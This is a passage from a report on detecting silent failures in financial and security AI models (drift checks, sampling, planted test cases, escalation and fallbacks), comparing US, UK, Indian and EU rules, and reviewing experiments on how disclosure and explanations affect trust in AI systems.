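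A rule that requires two checks to agree before raising an alarm would miss any failure that only one check can detect, such as concept drift that appears only in outcome labels. It makes more sense to let a single check trigger an alarm when its evidence is strong. If a screening system clears a fictitious test customer who has the details of someone on the sanctions list, staff do not need a second signal. If a stability index reaches 0.26, just above the usual limit, they can wait for a second signal before raising an alarm.

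Security teams have an additional problem because their detectors already produce alerts about files and network connections. If the monitor's alarms go into the same queue, a warning that a detector is failing may sit among thousands of that detector's alerts. The alarms should go through a separate channel to whoever is responsible for the detector.

Staff may also see an alarm and have no authority to act on it. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's work with firms. According to National Law Review's summary, *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them. When risks emerged, staff therefore had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and adding controls later left gaps.

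Even with an escalation route, people may disagree about what to do. Das and Ghoshal ask in the Hindustan Times who should prevail if the staff who validate a lending model want to restrict it and the business side wants to keep making loans. They argue that a lender has to settle this before the model deteriorates. Once it has deteriorated, the business side would have to give up assured revenue to prevent losses that nobody has yet seen.

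The last reason is that people may trust the model more than the alarm. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents chose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. The survey doesn't show how often their colleagues ignore alarms, but a firm can measure this by recording what happens after each alarm.

### A monitoring system for a lender and a security team

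This example uses a lender and a security team. The lender's credit model scores 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000, and the security team's malware detector checks 56,000 files a week. The table lists eight steps in a sensible order for adding them. The hours are assumed for illustration and exclude initial set-up.

| Step | Lender, hours a month | Security team, hours a month | Main support |
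|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the incoming data | 8 | 8 | Experiments and real cases |
| 2. Track the number and mix of decisions | 4 | 4 | Real cases |
| 3. Make a label-free estimate | 8 | 4 | Experiments, mostly on covariate shift |
| 4. Label a small sample quickly | 25 | 67 | Statistical theory |
| 5. Plant test cases | 2 | 4 | Experiments and real cases |
| 6. Name a person who must respond | 12 | 16 | Real cases and supervisors' advice |
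| 7. Prepare a fallback | 8 | 8 | Mostly convention |
| 8. Record every alarm | 1 | 2 | Convention |
| Total | 68 | 113 | |

Based on a 160-hour working month, this is about 40% of a full-time job for the lender and 70% for the security team. Labelling a sample takes the most time because people have to examine the cases.

**Incoming data.** Data checks come first because a broken feed, such as the failed join described earlier, makes later results misleading. The lender should check for missing or impossible values, outdated tables and failed joins. The security team should check that every computer is still sending logs, and send a test record every minute. Leest and colleagues' experiments support using pipeline logs in this way. The common alarm limits for the stability index are only a convention. The table includes two hours a week for reviewing failed checks.

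A lender can track how many decisions its system makes and the approval rate for each type of customer and sales channel. With 10,000 applications, chance typically moves a 60% approval rate by about half a percentage point, so a change to 62% is worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, such as a new partner that sends better applicants.

The security team should treat an unusual lack of alerts as an alarm. Suppose a detection rule normally produces three independent alerts a day. A day without alerts has a 5% chance of happening by luck, so it is weak evidence of a failure. An alarm triggered by three such days in a row would be false only about once in 23 years. A rule that normally produces one alert a month needs a different check, because a week of silence is normal.

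A gradual fall in alerts matters too, as with the ageing malware detectors in *LAMDA*. This check takes little time because software can count the alerts, but staff have to update the normal range for that count when the business changes.

The lender can make a label-free estimate by averaging its model's calibrated default probabilities, with a correction for changes in the mix of customers. The security team can make one by tracking the share of files its detector flags as unusual, without sending every such file to an analyst. There is good evidence that this step works when only the mix of cases changes, but weak evidence that it works under concept drift. A normal reading should therefore never cancel an alarm based on real outcomes. The lender's eight hours are for recalibrating the estimate each month and investigating large movements.

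The lender can get quick labels from a small sample by tracking missed first instalments, at almost no extra cost. If 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, a rise to 1.5% among 6,000 new loans is about four times the typical chance variation. Missed first payments reveal fraud and obviously unaffordable loans better than they reveal problems that develop slowly.

They also don't cover rejected applicants. For these applicants, the lender can ask experienced underwriters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the model's score. Reviewing 50 applications a month takes 25 hours at half an hour each. If underwriters normally disagree with the model on 10% of applications, about 70 reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. These reviews are still opinions about who would repay, so to get actual outcomes the lender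 would have to approve a few rejected applicants at random and accept the losses.

Each month, the security team can have analysts examine 400 randomly chosen files that the detector passed, which takes 67 hours at ten minutes a file. At the error rates from *LAMDA*, the sample would contain an average of 0.13 malicious files with a sound detector and 4.7 with the aged one. An alarm set at two or more malicious files would have about a 95% chance of detecting a failure of that size, and a sound detector would trigger it less than 1% of the time. Smaller failures would need a larger sample, and the calculation assumes that analysts recognise the malware.

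Random samples are less practical when the harmful cases are rare and the failure is moderate. For the fraud model in this report's first table, frauds made up 0.41% of passed payments, rising to 0.71% when the model caught half as many frauds. A bank would have to check about 3,400 passed payments for an 80% chance of noticing this change, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At five minutes a call, this takes about 280 hours. The bank could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from payments with higher fraud scores and weighting the results, but it should include some from every score range.

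Firms can plant test cases to check that their systems still work. A lender can run the same 200 old applications through its model every night and compare the scores with the previous ones. A security team can place a harmless copy of a known attack on an isolated computer and check that an alert reaches an analyst. The test should cover the whole route from detector to analyst, because a working detector may send its alerts to an address that nobody reads. Staff should also label the test cases so that they can be excluded from the real statistics.

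Experiments on language-model services and several of the documented failures support the use of planted cases, although these cannot reveal changes in the world. Planted cases can also test the monitors themselves. Wu's 67 checks that had been running empty commands would have failed such a test on the first day.

A firm with little time could start with data checks, decision counts and planted cases. These take the lender 14 hours a month and the security team 16, and they would have caught most of the documented failures. But most of those failures involved fixed code or rules, so the checks may catch a smaller share of failures in learned models.

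Each alarm needs a named person who is responsible for it and has the authority to restrict the model, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a firm must decide before an incident who has the power to switch off a model, because the model can repeat a mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone notices a pattern. The documented failures support this advice, but they do not show whether one arrangement works better than another.

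Das and Ghoshal recommend several levels of response. An early warning might lead only to closer monitoring. Stronger evidence could justify stricter approval limits, smaller loans, manual review or a pause for one group of customers. The lender would suspend the model only if the evidence reached a level agreed beforehand. Staff can act on uncertain evidence more easily this way because they don't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping all lending. The table assumes that the lender investigates two alarms a month for six hours each, and that the security team investigates four a month for four hours each.

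As a fallback, Das and Ghoshal suggest the last validated model, a cautious set of rules, narrower eligibility or more manual underwriting. They stress that the fallback must handle the real volume of applications, or the lender will be forced back to a model it no longer trusts. Reviewing 10,000 applications a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff. A lender with five underwriters could review only 16% of them.

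A cautious fallback also harms some people. If the lender returns to old-fashioned underwriting, it will probably refuse people with short credit histories first. The security team could use another company's scanner, provided it does not depend on the same vendor or data. The hours in the table cover three people practising the switch for one day every three months. Practising is mostly convention, but only a trial can show how long the switch takes and how much the fallback loses.

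A firm's record of each alarm should include when the alarm came, who responded, what they did, what they found and when outcome labels showed whether there was a real failure. The firm should also record failures that someone noticed without an alarm. Otherwise, it could raise its alarm threshold, get fewer false alarms and conclude that the monitor had improved when it was missing more failures.

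These records take time to become informative. If four of the first 20 alarms are genuine, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 6% to 44%. Firms could learn faster by pooling anonymised records. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants wanted more sharing of good and bad practice.

### The rules for banks' models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2) replaced the main US guidance on monitoring banks' models, SR 11-7 from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring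 models.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* addresses silent failures in substance. It describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Under the guidance, banks should compare the model's output with real outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if the difference exceeds their limits. They should also monitor vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

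However, the guidance sets no limits or intervals, and it gives no method for monitoring models in the months before outcomes arrive. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. This flexibility is reasonable for setting thresholds, since a mortgage model and a card-fraud model need different ones. But the flexibility also makes it easier for a bank to postpone monitoring that costs money now and may not prevent a loss for years.

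The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. For these systems, a bank should use its own risk management to determine the right controls. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Until the agencies set out their expectations, the detailed guidance on monitoring covers a US bank's credit model but not a generative AI assistant that summarises the same loan applications.

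The definition of "model" also excludes fixed rules that are not based on a statistical, economic or financial theory. It would probably exclude a simple check against a sanctions list, like the one that failed at Starling.

India is moving in the opposite direction. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published draft guidance on 24 June 2026 and accepted comments until 24 July. According to Das and Ghoshal in the Hindustan Times, the draft covers rule engines and even spreadsheets that help decide who gets a loan. Each model would need board-approved oversight throughout its life, and different people would have to build, validate and audit it. Lenders would have to be able to switch off each model, and they would have to keep retired models and their records for ten years.

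The ten-year rule could help with silent failures, since a lender may need an old model as a fallback and to find out which past decisions were wrong. The broad definition has a drawback, because a lender may have thousands of spreadsheets and only a few people to check them. Das and Ghoshal expected a final version of the rules within months. Their company could gain business from stricter rules, but their account of the draft does not depend on that interest.

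The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks as part of the Bank of England, published its model risk management principles, SS1/23, in 2023. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* explains that the principles do not single out any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. They therefore have no general gap in coverage for generative AI, unlike the US guidance.

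Supervisors' requirements are harder to apply to generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (June 2026) record concerns that firms often classify such systems as high-risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to match controls to the actual risk. Members also noted that a system may contain several models that change independently, and recommended testing the whole system as well as its parts. For an assistant that reads filings, this means checking the final answer even if the search tool and the language model each pass their own tests.

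### Resilience rules and the EU AI Act

Operational resilience rules apply to services rather than models. UK firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, the greatest disruption they can accept. They must show that they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby notes that firms have had to meet these requirements in full since 2025, and that their tests must include any AI system that supports an important service.

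The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and oversee outside providers. It covers AI systems that support a financial service because they count as technology under the act.

The EU AI Act deals more directly with whether a system works properly. It classifies AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A firm that uses the system must monitor it too, but a bank can meet this duty by following existing internal-governance rules under financial law.

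These high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July.

| Rules | Status | Concern with correct decisions | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Since April 2026; not enforceable in itself | Direct | Excluded |
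| UK principles SS1/23 | Published in 2023 | Direct | Included, but hard to apply |
| India's draft | Comments closed in July 2026 | Direct | Included |
| EU AI Act, high-risk credit systems | Postponed to December 2027 under the May 2026 deal | Direct | Included if it assesses creditworthiness |
| UK resilience rules | Fully applicable since 2025 | Mostly indirect | Included |
| EU's DORA | Since January 2025 | Mostly indirect | Included |

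### Whether existing rules are enough

UK regulators believe their existing rules can handle AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA holds firms responsible for the results of their AI systems, whoever built them. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not seeking new powers over AI for now.

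The case for this view is that technology changes faster than legislation. A rule that required today's drift test might soon force firms to run an outdated one, whereas holding firms responsible for customers' outcomes applies to any technology. Most of the firms at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Firms would have to pay to comply with new rules, so their support is not strong evidence that the current rules are sufficient. Several firms also said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative AI spread, and wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes.

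Shelby makes the main opposing argument. Resilience rules grew out of experience with outages, where a service is either available or unavailable. Grey failures, in which the system keeps running, don't fit this division, and Shelby argues that AI makes them the normal kind of failure. A service that is always wrong can therefore stay within a firm's impact tolerance as long as it remains available.

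Suppose the lender's impact tolerance is two days without loan decisions. A three-day outage breaches it, even if most applicants wait until the system returns. Now suppose the model keeps running for six months, but the default rate on approved loans rises from 8% to 11%. Out of 36,000 loans, the lender makes about 1,080 more bad ones than it would have at the old rate. This doesn't breach the tolerance, which only counts days of downtime.

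The argument is convincing for tolerances based only on time, but less so for the rules as a whole. SR 26-2 and SS1/23 cover how well models perform. DORA's definition of an incident includes damage to data integrity as well as availability, so a corrupted data feed might count, although a model that had become outdated probably would not. The FCA also requires firms to look after customers' outcomes, which a wrong decision can harm as much as a missing one.

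The remaining problem is partly organisational. Shelby observes that model risk specialists usually check whether an AI system is accurate and fair, while a separate resilience team plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of systems. The specialists may therefore know that a model is getting worse without knowing which services depend on it, and the resilience team may have an excellent plan for an outage when the model can fail without causing one. Shelby infers this from how firms are organised and does not measure how often it leads to a missed failure.

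Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as failed. The lender might set the limit at an 11% default rate. Because of concept drift, it could not enforce this limit with the label-free estimate alone and would also need limits for early signs, such as missed first instalments. A supervisor could not set the same limits for every firm, and a firm that chose its own might pick ones that are easy to meet.

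Incident reporting alone will not solve the problem of silent failures, because firms can report only the failures they notice. According to Legal 500, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, confirmed in October 2026 that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This could help firms learn from one another's mistakes. But if supervisors compared firms by the number of reports, those with the best monitoring might look the least safe because they detect more failures.

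Regulators have so far offered security teams mainly observations. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes two publications from September 2026, one by the FCA and one by the Bank of England, on using advanced AI models in cyber defence. Neither added new rules. Firms told the FCA that the value of these models depended less on the model itself than on its harness, meaning the tools, data and controls around it. Testing the model alone would therefore miss many of the ways the system could fail.

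Supervisors could test for silent failures without new legislation by including them in the scenarios that resilience rules already require. A bank could feed corrupted data to a copy of its credit model, or make a copy of its malware detector let a known attack through, while the real systems continued to protect customers. The staff on duty would not know when the test began. The bank would record how long they took to notice, who decided to act, and whether the fallback could handle a normal day's work.

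## Experiments on transparency and trust

A firm that monitors its AI systems also has to decide what to tell clients and staff about those systems. It can disclose five things, and an experiment on disclosing one of them is only weak evidence about disclosing the others.

| What the firm discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| That it uses AI | "A model helps us decide on loan applications." |
| How the system reached a decision | "We declined your application mainly because of a debt collection account." |
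| How accurate the system has been | "Last year, about six in ten of the payments we blocked were honest." |
| That it monitors the system | "A separate check looks for signs that the model is failing." |
| That the system has failed | "In March, a fault gave 4,000 customers the wrong score." |

### Trust and well-placed trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on a system. It is well placed if people rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. A disclosure can increase trust without making it better placed. For example, if a lender's explanations persuade every customer to accept every decision, trust is complete, but customers no longer catch any mistakes.

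*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, records each person's judgement before and after the AI's advice. This gives two measures of well-placed trust: reliance on good advice and resistance to bad advice. Suppose an analyst is wrong at first and the AI is right on 20 alerts. If the analyst switches to the right answer on 15 of them, reliance on good advice is 75%. Suppose also that the analyst is right at first and the AI is wrong on ten other alerts. If the analyst keeps the right answer on only four, resistance to bad advice is 40%. The AI has corrected 15 mistakes and caused six, so it still helps, but a more persuasive AI might cause more mistakes than it corrects.

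Very high and very low trust both cause errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked people to rate their trust in an AI assistant and compared these ratings with their decisions. Higher trust correlated with more acceptance of wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and less rejection of right advice (−0.74 to −0.90). People accepted wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10. A firm that tries only to maximise trust should therefore expect more of its staff and clients to follow a failing model.

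### Telling people that AI is involved

The best-known experiments on disclosing AI use found that disclosure lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, attribute the loss to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 18% among investors who learned that a company had used AI in an advertisement, and by 20% among clients who learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or mandatory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

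These experiments do not show that clients would react the same way to a fraud model. Many people expect a designer to do the work personally, but few cardholders think an employee checks each payment before it goes through. The reaction also depends on how the use of AI is disclosed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures about AI in news writing with different levels of detail and found that only some lowered readers' trust.

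Experiments with financial advice found little sign that people reject AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, by the Ontario Securities Commission (a Canadian regulator) and the Behavioural Insights Team (a research company), describes an experiment in which people invested a hypothetical $20,000 after a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. Participants followed the three sources about equally closely, and the small differences were not significant. They followed sound suggestions more closely than unsound ones, so their trust was at least partly well placed.

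In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI advice changes people's decisions. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same product information, and could revise their choice. The researchers told them that an AI system had made the recommendation, but not which one.

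After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in the final portfolios. People who received the risky advice took more risk, but their return relative to risk was not detectably different. Half of the participants saw a short rationale for the advice, which had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it.

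If an investment firm's provider silently replaced one of these models with the other, clients would receive very different advice from the same data. Based on these figures, more than a third of that difference would carry over to their savings, even though none of them followed the advice blindly.

### When people see a model make mistakes

People often give up on a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if they would make worse ones themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested it in five studies. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would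 determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger when ranking US states by number of air passengers. But participants who had seen both sets of forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it perform. The table gives the approximate size of this drop, calculated from the published test statistics.

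| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 40 points | 33 points |
| Air passengers, own forecasts | 410 | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| Air passengers, repeated with more people | 1,036 | 16 points | 12 points |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 24 points | 17 points |

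In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the preference for their own forecasts persisted under three different bonus schemes.

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own, larger errors mostly didn't lower their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants who were equally confident in the model and in themselves usually bet on themselves.

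Participants in these studies watched the model miss 10 or 15 times in a row, because almost no forecast was exactly right. Clients of a bank that publishes its model's accuracy would see only one summary figure, which is milder but might still have an effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research suggesting that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakens as an algorithm's past performance becomes more transparent.

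Later results are mixed. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review, cites a 2017 experiment that also found people relied less on an algorithm after it made errors. But a laboratory experiment on investing with 114 students in Germany found no algorithm aversion. In each session, the student with the best test scores acted as fund manager, and the others chose ten times between investing with that student and with an algorithm. At equal fees, 56% chose the algorithm at the start. The share fell to 44% by the fourth and fifth rounds, then rose to 63% in the last two. Students responded about equally to the fund manager's performance and the algorithm's. When fees differed, more than 80% chose the cheaper option.

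Several differences could explain why this experiment found no aversion. The students always saw both sets of results, the alternative was another person rather than themselves, and every investor knew that luck affected the outcome. The students also made ten choices, so they had time to return to the algorithm. This suggests that a client's first reaction to a published error may not last. However, *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024) found in another laboratory experiment that people were less willing to use a superior algorithm when they could lose money, as bank customers often can.

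Two remedies for algorithm aversion have some experimental support. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021) replicated a 2018 study by Dietvorst's team, in which people became more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its results, even by only a few per cent. A lender could give underwriters this freedom, but it would have to check whether their adjustments improved the decisions. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Emphasising that an algorithm does learn reduced this aversion. A firm that has retrained its model after a failure therefore has good reason to say so, but should do so only after checking that the retraining worked.

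### Whether explanations help borrowers find mistakes

Explanations of credit decisions could give warning of a failure if they help borrowers recognise wrong decisions and complain. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five hypothetical credit decisions, two correct and three wrong, and earned money for accepting the correct ones and challenging the wrong ones. The decisions came from a simple algorithm that the researchers had built from real credit files.

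Each participant received one of four explanations, assigned at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed the features the algorithm had used and their importance. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly.

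| Decision | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Correct rejection | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Wrong: used a false record of debt collection | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Wrong: relied on a single feature | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Wrong: ignored relevant features | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Average | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

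Nearly everyone noticed the false record, which they could check against the applicant's profile. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's logic. In one, the algorithm rejected an applicant who earned £280,000 a year because it never considered income. Half of those who saw all the available data challenged this decision, but fewer than a third of those who saw the exact rule did. The researchers suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, rather than whether the rule made sense. The extra information may also have made the mistake harder to find.

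Showing people the exact rule made them worse at judging which decisions to trust. Both groups accepted about 95% of the correct decisions, but people who saw all the data and the rule accepted 39% of the wrong ones, compared with 27% for people who saw only the data. Those who saw the rule did not notice this effect. 76% of them were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of the data-only group, and they were also more likely to say they had enough information.

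Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help at all. Three of the five decisions were wrong, far more than a customer should meet in practice, and real borrowers know their own finances better than an invented applicant's. The researchers' definition of a mistake was also debatable, because a real lender might reasonably reject someone with a recent debt collection whatever their income. Still, the sample was large and the researchers assigned explanations at random, so the harm from the exact rule in this task is well established.

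The most useful result for early warning is how well people detected false data. A lender that shows each applicant the main data it used could learn about a pipeline fault from the first complaints. If a fault gave 1,000 applicants a false debt record and only 2% complained, 20 people would still report the same error. Applicants are much less likely to notice concept drift, because their own data are correct and they can't see how other borrowers with the same features are repaying.

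### Scores and explanations for fraud analysts

Staff see many more decisions than any client does, so they are more likely to notice when a model has gone wrong. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested whether scores and explanations help staff judge individual payments. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer whose model had scored them as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. About 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

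They reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. They first saw only the transaction details, and then also the model's fraud score, a form of displayed confidence. In the remaining five conditions, they saw an explanation along with the score. Three of these used standard explanation methods to list the six features that most influenced the score. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

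| What analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Average time per decision | Frauds identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 49% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49% |
| Score and a standard explanation | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 seconds | 38% to 41% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 39% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 30% |

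The score made analysts faster and led them to decline fewer legitimate payments, but it did not help them catch more fraud. Explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, yet analysts felt more certain. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with the standard explanations. They were less confident with the placebo explanations, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a useless one, but this did not affect their performance.

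Most of the time saved by the score probably came from fewer referrals. Analysts passed 5.9% of payments to a senior colleague when they saw only the payment details and 2.2% when they also saw the score. The researchers counted each referral as an extra 600 seconds, so this would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Fewer referrals are a benefit if the model is sound, but a silently failing model's score could also remove doubts that would have led analysts to refer a payment, which the experiment did not test.

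The experiment also doesn't establish whether explanations cause analysts to miss fraud. Their detection rate was about ten percentage points lower with the standard explanations than with the score alone, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be chance. All three analysts also saw the details first, then the scores, then the explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

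An earlier study with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations. Analysts were less accurate with the model's score than without it, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, half of the transactions in that test were fraudulent, and the study measured accuracy without considering the value of each payment. The later study used a realistic share of fraud and counted the money lost, so its results are a better guide for a bank, even though it had only three analysts.

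Evidence from security teams is more limited. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fieldwork in a security operations centre, where analysts used an AI companion that investigated alerts and wrote reports. They were suspicious of the reports until they could check the AI's searches in screenshots. They changed verdicts they disagreed with and found a few cases where the AI had made mistakes or invented facts. Their trust looks well placed, and it suggests that analysts benefit more from evidence they can check than from an account of the model's reasoning. But the researchers observed only one tool, which management had not officially approved and analysts used at their own risk. Analysts may become less careful once their employer endorses a tool.

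*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments test how displayed confidence affects security analysts, especially in situations where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Most security work fits that description, since a missed intrusion can do far more harm than an hour spent on a harmless alert.

The same problem applies to a monitor's alarms. If only one alarm in 11 is genuine, as in the earlier example of a bank with 50 models, staff who believe every alarm will usually be wrong, and those who ignore them all will miss every failure. A bank could show each check's record next to its alarm, such as "4 of the last 20 alarms from this check were genuine", so that staff can respond more strongly to checks with better records. This is sensible, but the experiments described here do not test it.

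### Disclosing safeguards and failures

Firms already use oversight as a selling point. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) notes that the investment company Vanguard distinguishes its advice service from a fully automated competitor by offering access to human experts. It is less clear whether clients give a firm credit for technical safeguards.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. Three groups had an automated adviser. The first learned nothing about its quality, the second read that a well-known inspection agency had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof had verified that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

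| Adviser | Average trust, out of 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| Automated, verified | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

Neither safeguard had a significant effect on trust or on the amount invested, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The average investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified adviser than with the unchecked one (95% confidence interval about −€3,200 to €11,900). People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although they had learned almost nothing about how it chose investments. After learning whether their investment had made or lost money, participants gave substantially different trust ratings, so the outcome mattered more to them than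 the safeguard.

A certificate or a proof describes a system before anyone uses it, whereas a monitor watches it afterwards. A client might value a monitor more, because it means someone will act when something goes wrong, or less, because it is a reminder that something could go wrong. None of the experiments in this section told participants that a monitor was watching the system or had caught an earlier failure. This is the most important gap in the evidence for a firm that wants to be open about early warning. Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* and found mostly surveys, with few experiments or studies that follow people over time.

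The closest evidence on disclosing failures comes from errors that the client has already seen. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of automated financial advice. One error damaged their trust, and a brief explanation afterwards restored 79% to 92% of the loss, depending on the measure. People with more financial knowledge recovered more. This is encouraging for firms that explain their failures promptly, but the experiment measured trust in the adviser, and a good explanation could also restore trust in an adviser that was still faulty.

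A silent failure presents a harder choice, because clients may never find out unless the firm tells them. In an article on their experiments, the University of Arizona researchers report that disclosing AI use reduces trust less than being exposed by someone else. If the same holds for failures, the best policy for a firm that cares only about trust depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose trust would fall by 10 points after disclosure and by 25 after exposure. Staying silent would then reduce trust less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 40%. The argument that honesty protects trust is therefore weakest for the failures that are hardest to discover, and clients need firms to have a legal duty to disclose those failures.

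Clients may also give a firm little credit for catching a failure early. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people lost trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of its severity. If this applies to banks, clients could lose as much trust over a fault that a monitor stopped in three days as over one that ran for three months. Firms would then have less reason to publish the small failures that others could learn from.

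Researchers could test this directly by having four groups of participants read different statements about an automated adviser and then use it for several rounds. One group's statement would not mention monitoring. The other three groups would read either that a monitor watches the adviser, that the monitor once caught a failure in three days, or that a customer once discovered a failure after three months. The adviser would give some good and some bad advice, so that the researchers could measure whether participants trusted the right advice as well as how much they trusted the adviser overall. With about 390 people per group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 50% of one and 60% of the other followed the advice. The experiment would need about 1,570 people in total, far fewer than the FCA's.

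### Whether openness helps fraudsters and attackers

The main security objection to openness is that fraudsters and attackers read disclosures too. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that one long-term cost of missed fraud is that criminals who discover lax controls bring more fraud to the same site. If a threshold were published, criminals would not have to discover it themselves.

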